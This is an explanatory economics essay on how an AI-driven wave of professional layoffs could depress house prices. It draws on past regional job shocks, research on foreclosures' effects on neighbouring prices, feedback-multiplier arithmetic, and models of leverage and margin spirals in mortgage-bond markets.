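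**Energy cities after 2014.** Oil prices fell about 66% from their 2014 peak, nearly as much as the 70% drop of the 1980s, which led Duca (2015) to ask, *Will Oil Decline Lead to a House Price Bust?* In Houston, building permits in the third quarter of 2015 were 26% lower than a year earlier, December sales were down nearly 10%, and sellers cut their asking prices, according to Planetizen's *Oil Woes* (2016). But there was no bust or wave of foreclosures. The Texas Real Estate Research Center describes statewide home sales as resilient in 2015 and 2016. Houston lost tens of thousands of energy jobs, but other employers were hiring, so total employment barely changed. Slides from the Dallas Fed give two more reasons why the outcome differed from the 1980s. Texas had built less before oil prices fell, and banks had stricter rules and bankers who remembered the earlier bust.

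By the usual estimates, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, spread over many manufacturing towns. House prices in the most exposed areas generally rose less than elsewhere, but there was no sudden local crash like Houston's. Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues (2022), in *Import Competition and Household Debt*, found that household debt rose in exposed regions because owners borrowed against their homes to make up for lost income, mainly where house prices were rising strongly. The borrowing helped families get by, but it used up their equity just before the national crash.

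Saadi (2024), in *Import Competition and Bank Portfolio Rebalancing*, found that new mortgage lending, by contrast, fell in counties exposed to import competition between 1999 and 2006, while the banks most affected there lent more elsewhere, often at high interest to people with weak credit records. A job shock in one region can thus lead to riskier loans in another.

House prices may also stay low after a town's job market has recovered. Gray and Wright (2021) studied the surge in trade through container ports in the 1970s and found that most of the local harm from imports was short-lived, but the effect on home prices and rents persisted. They attribute this to how long houses last.

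### Washington, San Francisco, Seattle and Boston

Washington is the closest current example of a rich city losing professional jobs quickly. Pessin and Tringali (2026) report in *Mixed Signals*, a Richmond Fed update, that the area lost about 60,000 federal jobs and nearly 56,000 private ones in the year to March 2026, or roughly 3% of all jobs there. The research institute Brookings counted a smaller loss of 1.7% over 2025, which was still the largest of any major metropolitan area.

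Houses now took an average of 50 days to find a buyer, up from 35 two years earlier, in March 2024. Listings were up by nearly 50% but sales by only 7%, and about 24,000 more people had moved out than in during the year to July 2025. Brookings' *A housing market on the precipice* reports that rents fell by 1% to 4% after inflation in every part of the region. Sale prices dipped modestly and then began to recover. Prices per square foot in the city itself were 25% below their 2019 level after inflation, but much of that fall came earlier, from remote work and higher mortgage rates, and it was largest for flats.

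So far, Washington resembles the early part of Houston's downturn, without the crash in prices. This fits the idea that owners with savings at first refuse to sell for less. They may also never have to, because one bad year of layoffs is much less than Houston's loss of one job in eight over five years.

For San Francisco, Seattle and Boston, the slumps of the early 1990s are probably better guides than Lafayette or Detroit. California lost as many as 150,000 defence jobs after the Cold War, many of them held by engineers, while New England suffered defence cuts, a recession and a collapse in commercial property at the same time. House prices in Los Angeles fell by about a quarter over six years. Seattle relies on Amazon and Microsoft for many of its jobs, much as Peoria, Illinois, one of the 21 busts, relied on the machinery maker Caterpillar. Caterpillar was Peoria's largest employer, and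 it cut jobs and pay in the early 1980s. Boston's hospitals and universities make its economy more varied, though they also employ many people whose work AI could do.

Severe local job losses do not always cause a lasting fall in house prices. After the dot-com crash, the San Jose area lost around one job in six between 2001 and 2004, a larger and faster loss than Houston's, but house prices dipped only briefly. Mortgage rates were falling, credit was easy to get, and most people expected the technology industry to recover. All three conditions might be absent during a wave of AI-driven job losses. In particular, a programmer who believed the old job was gone for good would have little reason to keep an expensive house.

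A suburb's risk depends on how many owners have large mortgages as well as how many have jobs exposed to AI. Martin (2026) reports in *Mortgage belt suburbs most exposed to AI job risk* that the Australian data firm FoundIt combined the two and rated hundreds of suburbs as high risk, mostly places where white-collar workers had recently bought with small deposits. In one part of Kellyville, in Sydney, managers and professionals make up over half the workforce, and just 17% of homes are owned outright. Brisbane seemed safer because many of its recent arrivals had brought equity from selling houses in the south. These ratings are based on modelled job risk and have not yet been tested against actual job losses in any suburb.

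### AI wealth in the same housing markets

AI is currently raising house prices in San Francisco, the city where the scenario has them falling fastest. A typical home there was worth $1.48 million in October 2026, up 17.2% from a year earlier, and asking rents were up about 26% (Carbonaro, 2026, *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*). More than three quarters of sales in September closed above the asking price. Delouya (2026), in *'A million dollars over asking'*, attributes the frenzy to AI wealth. The boom is very local, though. A different index shows prices up only 3.7% across the metropolitan area.

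A city with many AI companies has a partial hedge against falling house prices. If AI replaces a lot of office work, those companies should do well, and their staff can buy the houses that displaced workers need to sell. If AI falls short of expectations, technology shares may fall, but fewer people will lose their jobs to it. The hedge fails if AI companies need few staff, or if the profits go to shareholders who live elsewhere. It also helps some neighbourhoods more than others, since an engineer with $3 million in shares is unlikely to bid for a laid-off manager's flat in an outer suburb.

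Layoffs and falling share prices could still happen together. A technology company short of money would cut staff whether or not AI could do their work, and other employers might keep automating with the tools they already had. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq index fell 18% and Meta's shares fell 24%, though part of the market has since recovered. Suppose a Meta employee had $400,000 in shares for a 20% down payment, enough for a $2 million house. After a 24% fall, the shares would be worth $304,000, enough for a $1.52 million house. The most the employee could spend on a house with 20% down would fall by $480,000, even though their salary hadn't changed.

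If shares fell by 25% or more and unemployment rose above 5%, Sen expects that rents would weaken first, especially in cities such as Austin that have built a lot of flats. Sen does not expect many forced sales, because tens of millions of owners have low mortgage rates or no mortgage, and notes that national house prices never fell after the dot-com crash. This is less reassuring for recent buyers in San Francisco, who paid prices that reflect the AI boom and borrowed at 2026 interest rates.

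### When recent sales stop being a guide to value

Until a house sells, lenders can only estimate its value, using either an automated model or an appraisal by a professional valuer. Both start from recent sales of similar houses nearby. When prices fall quickly, those sale prices are out of date, and when few houses sell, the valuer has to look further back to find enough sales.

Suppose prices fall by 1.5% a month for ten months. The couple's $600,000 house is then worth about $516,000. The table compares this value with the average price of comparable sales over the past six or twelve months, assuming each sale becomes public a month after the buyer and seller agree on the price.

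| Basis of the estimate | Estimated value | LTV | Left after selling costs and repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True current price | $516,000 | 93% | $5,000 |
| Sales over the past six months | $548,000 | 88% | $35,000 |
| Sales over the past twelve months | $571,000 | 84% | $57,000 |

On paper the couple have a comfortable margin, but in one more month a sale will no longer repay the loan. Good valuers adjust for a falling market, which narrows the gap between the valuation and the likely sale price. But they need to know how fast prices are falling, which is hardest to judge when there are few sales.

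The houses that do sell may also be unusual. If most owners refuse to cut their prices, they sell only to the occasional buyer who will pay the old price, and the market looks stronger than it is. A change in the mix of houses sold can have a similar effect. In Washington the median sale price rose 12% between March 2024 and March 2026, while the median asking price fell 2%. This may be partly because fewer cheap flats were selling, in which case the 12% rise is a poor guide to what any particular house would sell for.

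American home sales fell from about 7 million in 2005 to about 4 million in 2008, and by early 2009 close to half of sales were foreclosures or short sales, according to the National Association of Realtors. The Case-Shiller national home price index fell by about 27% from peak to trough, while the federal housing regulator's index, which covers only homes with loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, fell by about 20%. The first figure would put the LTV on the couple's house at 110% and the second at 100%, so a lender using the regulator's index would have thought the couple still owed no more than the house was worth.

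Appraisals can also be wrong from the start. Bank regulators in Texas told the FDIC about development projects that cost $1 million to build but were appraised at $1.8 million. A $1.3 million loan against such a project looked cautious at 72% of the appraised value, but it was 130% of the cost. American home appraisers now work under stricter rules, and houses have more comparable sales than office blocks. But in a neighbourhood where the buyers and sellers all work in one shrinking industry, even an honest appraisal would be based on prices agreed when people still expected to keep their jobs.

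## How foreclosures lowered house prices after 2007

American house prices peaked in 2006, when unemployment was below 5%. Unemployment was still only 5.0% when the recession began in December 2007, and it peaked at 10.0% in October 2009. By then house prices had been falling for three years, and they continued to fall slowly until about the start of 2012.

After 2006, house prices fell before incomes did, which made layoffs more dangerous for lenders. The first defaults came mostly from subprime borrowers who had counted on refinancing or selling at a profit and could do neither once prices fell. At the end of 2009, almost a quarter of mortgaged homes were worth less than the debt on them, so many people who lost a job that year could not repay their mortgage by selling. In the AI scenario, people lose their incomes before house prices fall, so someone displaced in 2027 would probably still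 have equity when laid off.

More than 10% of mortgages were delinquent at the worst point in 2009, according to Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2015) in *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy*. Lenders foreclosed on about 8% of all owner-occupied homes between 2006 and 2013. Guren and McQuade (2019), in *How Do Foreclosures Exacerbate Housing Downturns?*, report that lenders made more than 20% of home sales for four years, while other sales fell by 65%. Prices fell by a third across all sales but by a quarter excluding foreclosed homes, because foreclosed homes sold cheaply and made up a growing share of the market. In Las Vegas, prices fell by nearly 60%, and lenders at one point made three of every four home sales.

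Falling prices also cause foreclosures, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that foreclosures lowered prices. To measure that effect, economists had to find differences in foreclosures that prices had not caused.

### How one foreclosure affects other houses

A lender that forecloses on a house usually wants to sell it soon, which adds competition for other sellers nearby. The house may also be in poor condition, because owners who expect to lose their home have little reason to maintain it and empty houses attract vandals. If the house sells cheaply, valuers may use that price to value the neighbours' houses. Foreclosures can also reduce the number of buyers, because a lender that has taken losses has less to lend and the former owner usually can't get another mortgage for several years.

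Much of the disagreement between the estimates arises because studies that compare houses on neighbouring streets miss most of the effect of tighter credit. They can detect the effect of a neglected garden, which is limited to one street, but a shortage of mortgages affects a whole city or country.

### What a foreclosed house sells for

*Forced Sales and House Prices* (Campbell, Giglio and Pathak, 2011) matched 1.8 million home sales in Massachusetts between 1987 and early 2009 to records of deaths, bankruptcies and foreclosures. It compared each forced sale with sales of similar homes in the same small area and year. Foreclosed homes sold for 27% less, versus 5% to 7% less for homes sold around the time of an owner's death and about 3% less for those sold around a bankruptcy.

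The need to sell quickly probably explains less than half of the 27% foreclosure discount. Bankrupt owners also need to sell quickly, but their discount was only about 5%, even in the year after filing. Campbell and colleagues attribute the larger foreclosure discount partly to vandalism and to the cost of protecting an empty house, which makes lenders accept low offers. A displaced professional who has to sell quickly but has looked after the house would presumably lose closer to 5%.

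For single-family houses, the foreclosure discount was 23%. If the couple's lender foreclosed while similar houses still sold for $600,000, it would get about $463,000, which is $17,000 less than the couple owes. An ordinary sale would repay the loan and leave the couple about $84,000 after selling costs. The discount was a few points smaller for more valuable buildings, so this lender might just break even, but a 20% down payment still protects a lender much less in a foreclosure than in an ordinary sale.

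### Competition or neglect

Campbell and colleagues also measured how foreclosures affected the prices of nearby homes. They compared homes sold in the year after a nearby foreclosure with those sold in the year before. To remove the effect of wider shocks, such as a factory closing, they checked whether the difference was larger within a tenth of a mile than within a quarter of a mile. A foreclosure 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) away lowered a home's price by about 1%. Without the before-and-after comparison, a foreclosure at that distance seemed to lower prices by 7% to 9%, close to the 9% that the US Treasury was quoting in 2009.

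A foreclosure lowered the price of each neighbouring house by only one per cent, but the total loss was large because many houses were affected. Campbell and colleagues calculated that the typical Massachusetts foreclosure in 2008 took $44,000 off the value of the house itself and $148,000 off the combined value of the houses around it. Across whole ZIP codes, however, low prices in forced sales did little to predict how ordinary house prices would change next.

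*Foreclosure externalities* (Gerardi, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2013) studied 958,513 homes that sold twice, in 15 large metropolitan areas. It compared homes in the same census block group (roughly 1,500 people) that were bought in the same year and sold in the same year. Each distressed property nearby lowered a home's sale price by 0.5% to just over 1%. The effect was already present while the borrower was behind on payments and still living in the house, and it faded about a year after the lender sold the house to a new owner. Vacant homes with seriously delinquent loans lowered nearby prices by 1.1%, and occupied ones by 0.6%. Lender-owned homes in good condition did not lower nearby prices. These results suggest that distressed homes lowered nearby prices because their owners neglected them.

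Evidence from San Francisco suggests that foreclosed houses lowered nearby prices by competing with other homes for buyers. Anenberg and Kung (2014), in *Estimates of the Size and Source of Price Declines*, used listing dates and found that other sellers reacted in the week a lender listed a foreclosed house, not the week before or after. This timing points to competition rather than neglect, because a house's condition doesn't suddenly worsen when it is listed. They found that competition lowered prices in every kind of area, and that neglect also did so in some. In the working-paper version, Anenberg and Kung (2012) found that any new listing within a tenth of a mile lowered prices by about 1%, whether or not it was a foreclosure.

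Two other studies looked for cases in which only one of the two effects could operate, and reached opposite answers:

- Hartley, in *The Effect of Foreclosures on Nearby Housing Prices*, compared foreclosures on single-family houses in Chicago with foreclosures on rented apartment buildings, which may be just as neglected but don't compete for the same buyers. The houses lowered nearby house prices by 1.3% and the apartment buildings had no clear effect, which implies that nearly all of the effect was competition. Gerardi and colleagues object that the estimate for apartment buildings is too imprecise to support this.
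- Fisher, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, in *The Role of Proximity in Foreclosure Externalities*, studied Boston condominiums. A foreclosure at the same address lowered prices by 2.5%, but one at a different address in the same condominium association had no effect, although the flats were close substitutes. This implies neglect.

Some of the conflict comes from differences in method. Campbell and colleagues subtract the low prices seen before a foreclosure because those prices may have caused it. Gerardi and colleagues think those low prices partly reflect an owner who had already stopped maintaining the house, in which case the subtraction removes some of the real effect. They acknowledge that their own comparison within block groups would miss the effect if foreclosures add to competition throughout a neighbourhood, because every house in the block group would lose value together. The Boston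 condominium comparison could have the same problem if buyers there choose among many associations.

Neglect and competition from extra listings probably both lower neighbours' prices, with neglect more common in poorer areas. Campbell and colleagues also found that foreclosures had larger effects on neighbours in cheaper areas. Competition should be the larger effect in the expensive suburbs where displaced professionals live. A laid-off engineer who sells before missing a payment spares the lender a loss, but the listing may lower the neighbours' prices about as much as a foreclosure would.

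### States where foreclosure was quicker

In 21 states, a lender has to sue the borrower before it can sell the house. Elsewhere it can sell after giving notice, which is cheaper and faster. The laws differ mostly because of accidents of legal history, and Mian and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups of states in earlier price growth, incomes, subprime lending or mortgage default rates. But in 2008 and 2009, delinquent owners were more than twice as likely to be foreclosed on in states that didn't require a lawsuit as in states that did. The foreclosure rate jumped even between neighbouring ZIP codes on either side of a state border.

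States that required lenders to go to court before foreclosing had fewer forced sales than states that didn't, although similar borrowers fell behind at similar rates in both. This comparison is about as close to an experiment as the crisis provides. Mian and colleagues estimated that when foreclosures raised the supply of houses by 10%, prices fell by 4 percentage points. Over 2007–09, price growth was 8 percentage points lower in a place with more foreclosures than 90% of others than in the median place. Home building and consumer spending also fell further where foreclosures were more common. The raw gap in prices between the two groups of states was larger. From mid-2006 to early 2009, prices fell 43% in states without the court requirement and 28% in the others, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #15*. These raw figures are less reliable evidence of the effect of foreclosures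 because the states without the requirement include California, Nevada and Arizona, which had some of the most extreme housing booms.

Prices later recovered faster in the states with quick foreclosures than in those with slow ones. *Those quick foreclosures had an economic cost*, in Chicago Booth Review, reports that by 2012 price changes over five years were about the same in both groups. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than for the fall. A fire sale would be expected to cause a temporary drop followed by a rebound, though owners who had to sell in 2009 missed the rebound.

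The 4-point estimate does not hold for every increase in houses for sale. Washington's listings rose by nearly 50%, which by simple proportion would mean a 20% fall in prices, but prices have not fallen nearly that much. An owner with savings is much more likely to hold out for a better offer than a lender paying to guard an empty house.

### Effects across a whole city

If foreclosures lower prices by 11% next door to a foreclosure and by 10% everywhere else in the city, a study that compares neighbouring streets will find an effect of only one percentage point. Guren and McQuade built a mathematical model of the housing market to estimate the citywide effect that such studies miss.

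In the model, buyers and sellers take time to find each other. Some owners want to move, and others run out of cash and default if they are underwater but stay put if they are not. Each foreclosure lowers the prices of other houses in three ways. Lenders lose money, and they ration mortgages when their capital runs low. The former owner can't buy again for some years. The remaining buyers become choosier, because they have a good chance of finding a cheap foreclosed house if they keep looking. Lower prices put more owners underwater, and the process repeats.

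Guren and McQuade fitted the model to the national fall in prices and sales and the number of foreclosures from 2006 to 2013. In the model, the bursting of the bubble accounted for 52.0% of the fall in ordinary (non-foreclosed) house prices, shut-out owners and choosy buyers for 25.4%, and rationing by lenders for 22.6%. So if ordinary prices fell by 25%, the bubble alone would have lowered them by only about 13%. The couple could still have sold and repaid their loan after a 13% fall, but not after a 25% one.

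Data from about 100 cities fit this account. Cities where house prices rose more during the boom then had disproportionately larger price falls, and prices fell most in cities that had both a big boom and, in 2006, many loans above 80% of the home's value.

The exact shares depend on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that only underwater borrowers default, but Ganong and Noel estimated that most underwater borrowers who defaulted would have done so even if they had not been underwater. If they are right, falling prices caused fewer defaults than the model implies, and the feedback was weaker. This matters less for foreclosures than for missed payments, because many borrowers with equity sell their homes before foreclosure. The model also leaves out new construction and buyers who pay cash.

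Guren and McQuade used the model to test whether slowing foreclosures helps. It does if enough borrowers regain their incomes in the meantime. If few do, the delay prolongs the slump and can make it worse. Consistent with this, prices fell less at first in states where foreclosures go through the courts, but those states had no clear advantage by 2012. Delay would therefore work much better for a wave of temporary layoffs than for the permanent loss of an occupation. In the model, it was more effective for the government to buy foreclosed houses and keep them off the market until demand recovered.

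### The feedback multiplier

Suppose a 1% fall in prices causes forced sales that lower prices by a further *k*%. (This is the fraction called *f* in the first example of a cascade.) The further fall of *k*% causes more forced sales, which lower prices by *k* × *k*, or *k*²%, and so on. The total fall is

*S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *k* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* − *kS* = 1 and

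*S* = 1 / (1 − *k*)

This is the feedback multiplier, and it holds as long as *k* is below 1. An initial fall of 10% becomes 14% if *k* is 0.3 (a multiplier of about 1.4) and 50% if *k* is 0.8 (a multiplier of 5). Guren and McQuade's result for ordinary house prices implies a multiplier of 1 / 0.52, or 1.9, and a *k* of 0.48.

Strong feedback also takes longer to have its full effect. If *k* is 0.3, the first fall and one round of forced sales account for over 90% of the total fall. If *k* is 0.8, reaching 90% takes ten rounds, which would last years because each foreclosure takes months. Governments would have time to intervene, but early figures would greatly understate the eventual slump.

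The size of *k* depends on three things: how many owners a 1% fall in prices leaves unable to repay their mortgages by selling, how many of those owners have run out of cash, and how much each forced sale lowers prices. The table shows *k* for an imaginary city with 100,000 mortgaged homes, of which 4,000 are for sale. The calculation uses Mian and colleagues' estimate, so 1% more houses for sale lowers prices by 0.4%. The other inputs are invented.

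| Owners newly unable to sell and repay after a 1% fall | Share of them out of cash | Extra forced sales | *k* | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 10% | 60 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,600 | 5% | 80 | 0.8 | 5 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in how many owners are close to negative equity. A 1% fall in house prices pushes very few owners into negative equity when most have a lot of equity, but far more when many owe nearly as much as their homes are worth. In 2011, 24% of the borrowers in JPMorgan Chase's records had a loan-to-value ratio between 80% and 100%. If they were spread evenly over that range, a 1% fall would have pushed about 1,100 owners into negative equity in a city of this size.

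Job losses raise the share of trapped owners without cash, shown in the second column. That share doubles between the second and third rows, and the multiplier rises from 1.4 to 2.5. Layoffs can therefore both start a fall in prices and make each further fall more damaging. Savings, unemployment benefits and forbearance lower the multiplier. With 1,600 trapped owners and 10% of them out of cash, *k* would be 1.6 and the formula would no longer work. In reality prices would not fall to zero, because investors and landlords would start buying, and eventually few vulnerable owners would be left to default.

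The formula also assumes that *k* stays the same as prices fall, which is a poor assumption for carefully made loans. In a new suburb where everyone has just bought with 20% down, a 15% fall in prices traps nobody, so *k* is close to zero. A fall of a few more points traps almost everyone at once. A lender watching only the early part of the fall would wrongly conclude that the feedback was weak.

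### A simulation of flood damage

*Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (Valle, Kandhai and colleagues, November 2026) reproduces this kind of sudden change in a simulation of up to 6,000 mortgage holders in Limburg, a Dutch province exposed to flooding from the river Meuse. Each simulated household has an income, savings, a loan and a location. Floods damage homes and put some people out of work. Households default if they run out of money. They may also default while they can still pay, if their neighbourhood has deteriorated badly and they are heavily in debt.

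In the most severe flood scenario, the share of borrowers foreclosed on each year rose from 0.42% to 0.91%, even with no effect of foreclosures on neighbours. Valle and colleagues then let each foreclosure lower the value of surrounding homes for a month. Even without floods, there were 1.5 times as many foreclosures as without this effect when each one lowered values by 15%, and 4.6 times as many when each lowered them by 20%. If the formula above applied to foreclosures, *k* would have risen from 0.33 to 0.78, although the effect of each foreclosure on values had grown by only a third.

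Foreclosures in the simulation either stayed isolated or joined cascades of 100 to 200, with little in between. Floods made large cascades more common but not larger. At the 15% setting, 31% of foreclosures were part of a large cascade without floods, compared with 45% in the most severe flood scenario. A wave of layoffs could have a similar effect by causing some defaults directly and leaving other households less able to absorb a fall in prices.

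The simulation's numbers don't transfer to layoffs. Valle and colleagues assume a loss of 15% or 20% on every home within about a mile, far more than the 1% that Campbell and colleagues measured for a home 80 metres away. The assumed loss is meant to include neighbours' greater willingness to walk away from their mortgages as well as lower prices, but Valle and colleagues had no data to set it and treat it as a stress test. The cascades also spread through households that can afford to pay, and defaults by such households were rare after 2007. The simulation holds market prices fixed, so it leaves out competition for buyers among forced sales, which is the effect the San Francisco evidence best supports.

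Valle and colleagues cite a better-supported figure from a 2019 study by Gupta, who found that each foreclosure caused 0.3 to 0.6 more within a tenth of a mile. If each of those caused further foreclosures at the same rate, the amplification would be serious but would die out, with one initial foreclosure leading to a total of 1.4 to 2.5, including itself.

### What carries over to sounder loans

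Sellers should compete with each other as they did in 2008, because buyers compare houses and not the sellers' loan files. Foreclosed houses should also sell at a discount again, though vandalism may account for less of it in expensive areas. Lenders would start losing money much later, because prices can fall a fair amount first if borrowers have put 20% down and sell as soon as they are in trouble. This would delay credit rationing, which begins only when lenders lose money and which caused over a fifth of the fall in ordinary prices in Guren and McQuade's model.

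AI-driven layoffs would shrink the pool of home buyers sooner than the 2008 crisis did, because a layoff removes a buyer at once, whether or not a foreclosure follows. After 2008, people generally left the market when they lost their homes, and many never returned. Bayer and colleagues found that among borrowers who fell seriously behind between 2008 and 2010 and did not get a loan modification, homeownership had dropped to about 47% by 2013 and was still around 45% in 2022, even though their credit scores had largely recovered.

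Massachusetts in the early 1990s may be a closer precedent for AI-driven unemployment than the national crisis, because the state lost jobs before subprime lending was common, although it also had a property boom beforehand. Campbell and colleagues found that foreclosures rose from 0.3% of home sales there in 1989 to over 9% in 1993, and were still 3% in 1998. The share was 26% in the first quarter of 2009.

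## How falling collateral values force investors to sell

Many investors buy mortgage-backed securities (MBS) partly with short-term loans, using the bonds as collateral. Their lenders can change the terms whenever a loan comes due, and investors who can't meet the new terms may have to sell some of their bonds by the next day. Bad news about mortgages can therefore force investors to sell within days, long before most of the affected homeowners miss a payment.

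### From a 2% fall in price to a $58 sale

Suppose an investor holds $100 of mortgage bonds, bought with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money. The lender's haircut, the share of the bonds' value it will not lend against, is 10%. If the price falls by 2%, the bonds are worth $98, the debt is still $90, and the investor has $8 left. At a 10% haircut, $8 is enough to hold only $80 of bonds, so the investor has to sell $18 of them to repay debt.

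If the lender also raises the haircut to 20%, the investor's $8 is enough for only $40 of bonds, so the investor has to sell $58. Most of that sale comes from the higher haircut rather than the loss. The table shows the effect of the same 2% fall on investors who began with more of their own money.

| Own money in $100 of bonds | Own money after the fall | Forced sale at a 10% haircut | Forced sale at a 20% haircut |
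|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | $18 | $58 |
| $20 | $18 | None | $8 |
| $50 | $48 | None | None |

When many investors are in the first investor's position, their sales lower the price again. At a constant 10% haircut, each 1% fall in price forces such an investor to sell about 9% of its bonds. If sales on that scale lower the price by another 0.5%, they force further sales, and each round's fall is half the previous one. The total fall is then twice the initial one, as in the feedback multiplier for houses.

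### When the usual buyers are short of money too

How far forced sales lower the price depends on who is left to buy. In Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's model, from *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), the firms that would pay most for a specialised asset are in the same business as its owner, because they know how to use it. An airline in trouble would normally sell its planes to another airline. But if the whole industry is in a slump, the other airlines have no cash either, and cannot borrow enough against the planes' future earnings to buy them. The planes then go to an outsider, who has less use for them and pays less.

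The model predicts large discounts when an entire industry is in trouble and small ones when only one firm is. Todd Pulvino tested this in 1998 using sales of used aircraft. He found that airlines short of money sold planes for about 14% less than the average market price in depressed years, but at no clear discount in good years.

Professionals are the usual buyers of expensive homes, so AI displacement would reduce the incomes of both the sellers and the people most likely to bid. A landlord might buy instead. Suppose a house costs $1.5 million and would rent for $6,000 a month. If the landlord keeps 65% of the rent after taxes, repairs and empty months, and wants a return of 5% a year, the house is worth $936,000 to them, or 38% less than its price. On the same assumptions, a $300,000 house that rents for $2,200 a month is worth about $343,000. These figures are invented, but houses in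 America's most expensive cities do cost much more relative to their rents. Landlords can therefore stop prices falling fairly soon in a cheap suburb, but in an expensive one prices may fall a long way before landlords will buy, unless AI company staff or other rich buyers step in first.

### Borrowing limits tied to the price of land

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, buyers lack money because of the slump. Kiyotaki and Moore's *Credit Cycles* (1997) added that a lower asset price can itself reduce how much buyers can borrow.

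Their model economy has farmers, who use land well but need to borrow, and "gatherers", who use it less well, have money to lend and face no borrowing limit. Lenders cannot force a farmer to work, so they lend no more than the land will be worth when the loan comes due:

*R* × *b*(*t*) ≤ *q*(*t*+1) × *k*(*t*)

Here *b*(*t*) is the loan, *R* is 1 plus the interest rate, *k*(*t*) is the amount of land the farmer holds, and *q*(*t*+1) is the price of land in the next period. Farmers borrow up to this limit and spend everything they can on land, which gives

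*k*(*t*) = [(*a* + *q*(*t*)) × *k*(*t*−1) − *R* × *b*(*t*−1)] / [*q*(*t*) − *q*(*t*+1)/*R*]

where *a* is the value of the crop that a unit of land produces for sale. The top line is the farmer's net worth: crop plus land minus debt. The bottom line is the down payment on each unit of land.

If each unit of land yields a crop worth $1 and the interest rate is 5%, the price of land settles at $21 a unit. A farmer can borrow $20 against each unit and has to put down $1. A farmer with 100 units has a crop worth $100, land worth $2,100 and a debt of $2,100 including interest, so net worth is $100, just enough for the down payments on 100 units. If the price of land unexpectedly falls by 1%, net worth drops by $21 to $79, whereas a crop 1% smaller than usual would reduce it by only $1.

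One bad harvest can nevertheless lower the price of land. Farmers with less money buy less land, so they harvest less the next year and buy less again. The gatherers have to take over the spare land for years, and they will do so only if it is cheaper to hold. Today's price reflects those future years, so it falls at once, which further reduces the farmers' net worth. In Kiyotaki and Moore's basic model, with a 5% interest rate, expectations about later years add 20 times as much to the fall in price as the first year does. With a middling assumption about how readily gatherers take up land, their formulas imply that a harvest 1% below normal lowers the price by 1% and the farmers' landholdings by 11%, whereas neither would change if nobody faced a borrowing limit.

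These numbers depend on farmers borrowing more than 95% of the price of their land and reinvesting everything they earn. *Credit Cycles Redux* (Cordoba and Ripoll, 2004) gave the model more standard assumptions about saving and production and found that borrowing limits usually amplified changes in output only slightly. There is little evidence from real land prices. *Collateral Constraints and Land Price Dynamics* (Kunieda and Kuwahara, 2026) found that land prices in Tokyo, Osaka and Hyogo followed the pattern the model predicts when borrowing limits bind, with a break around the collapse of Japan's property bubble in the early 1990s. But prices could follow the same pattern for other reasons, such as owners being slow to accept lower offers.

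Falling prices also affect American homeowners differently from the farmers. A farmer's loan lasts one period, so a lower land price immediately reduces how much the farmer can borrow. If a homeowner's house loses value, the mortgage lender cannot ask for more collateral as long as the owner keeps paying. The lower price limits borrowing only when someone takes out a new loan.

Falling house prices can prevent people from buying even if they keep their jobs. Suppose a couple with safe jobs owes $480,000 on a $600,000 house and wants to move to a similar house across town. Ignoring selling costs, their $120,000 of equity is enough for a 20% down payment. If all prices fall by 10%, their equity falls to $60,000, but a 20% down payment on the other house, which now costs $540,000, is $108,000. Unless they have other savings or find a lender who accepts a smaller down payment, they stay where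 they are. This removes both a buyer and a seller from the market, so it probably reduces the number of sales more than it reduces prices.

### Margins that rise when prices fall

In *Credit Cycles*, lenders always lend up to the full expected value of the land. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* lets lenders change their terms, as in the second step of the $100 example.

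In their model, some customers want to sell a security before others are ready to buy it. Speculators, such as dealers and hedge funds, buy it in the meantime, partly with borrowed money. Each lender sets the margin (here the same as the haircut) high enough that the price would fall by more than the margin only about 1% of the time.

Whether lenders raise or reduce the margin when a price falls depends on what they know. A lender who knows that a security is worth $100 and sees it trading at $90 can reduce the margin, because the price should recover. A lender who sees only the price may conclude that the security has become riskier and raise the margin. Speculators then have to sell, the price swings more, and the lender raises the margin again. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a margin spiral. A loss spiral can occur at the same time, as lower prices reduce the value of what speculators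 already hold.

When speculators have run up against their borrowing limits, the fall in price for each dollar they lose is

1 / (*D* − *M* − *L*)

*D* is larger when margins are high to begin with and when customers respond strongly to a lower price. *M* measures how much margins rise as the price falls, and *L* measures how much of the security speculators already own. Suppose *D* is 10. If *M* and *L* are both zero and speculators lose $1, the price falls by 10 cents. If either one is 3 and the other is zero, it falls by about 14 cents. If both are 3, it falls by 25 cents, so the two spirals together add 15 cents to the fall, while each alone adds about 4. If speculators have plenty of spare capital, a small loss doesn't affect the price.

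The price can also fall suddenly. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a security is worth $120 and speculators have $900. The market can settle at $120 with low margins or at about $94 with high margins. If the speculators lose $150 on something unrelated, the market can no longer settle at $120 and the price must drop sharply, although nothing about the security has changed.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had prepared for higher margins. It estimated that in a severe crisis, haircuts on AAA-rated commercial mortgage bonds would rise from 2% to 10%, so the same money would support only a fifth as many bonds. It therefore arranged many loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Even so, in September 1998 it could no longer fund its positions, and fourteen banks took it over. Fixing margins for a few weeks can protect an investor during a brief panic, but not if prices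 keep moving against its positions.

### Disagreement and the leverage cycle

John Geanakoplos, a Yale economist and partner in a hedge fund that trades mortgage securities, explained haircuts differently in *The Leverage Cycle* (2009). In his theory, investors disagree about what an asset will pay. The most optimistic ones buy it, and the least optimistic of those buyers sets the price. When optimists can borrow more, it takes fewer of them to buy the whole supply, so the buyer who sets the price is more optimistic and the price is higher.

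Suppose an asset will pay either $1 or $0.20. Investors' estimates of the chance that it will pay $1 are spread evenly from zero to 100%, and each investor starts with $1 in cash and one unit of the asset. If nobody can borrow, the price that balances buyers and sellers is $0.68. If lenders will advance $0.20 on each unit, which is safe because the asset will pay at least that much, the price is $0.75, even though the asset's prospects are the same.

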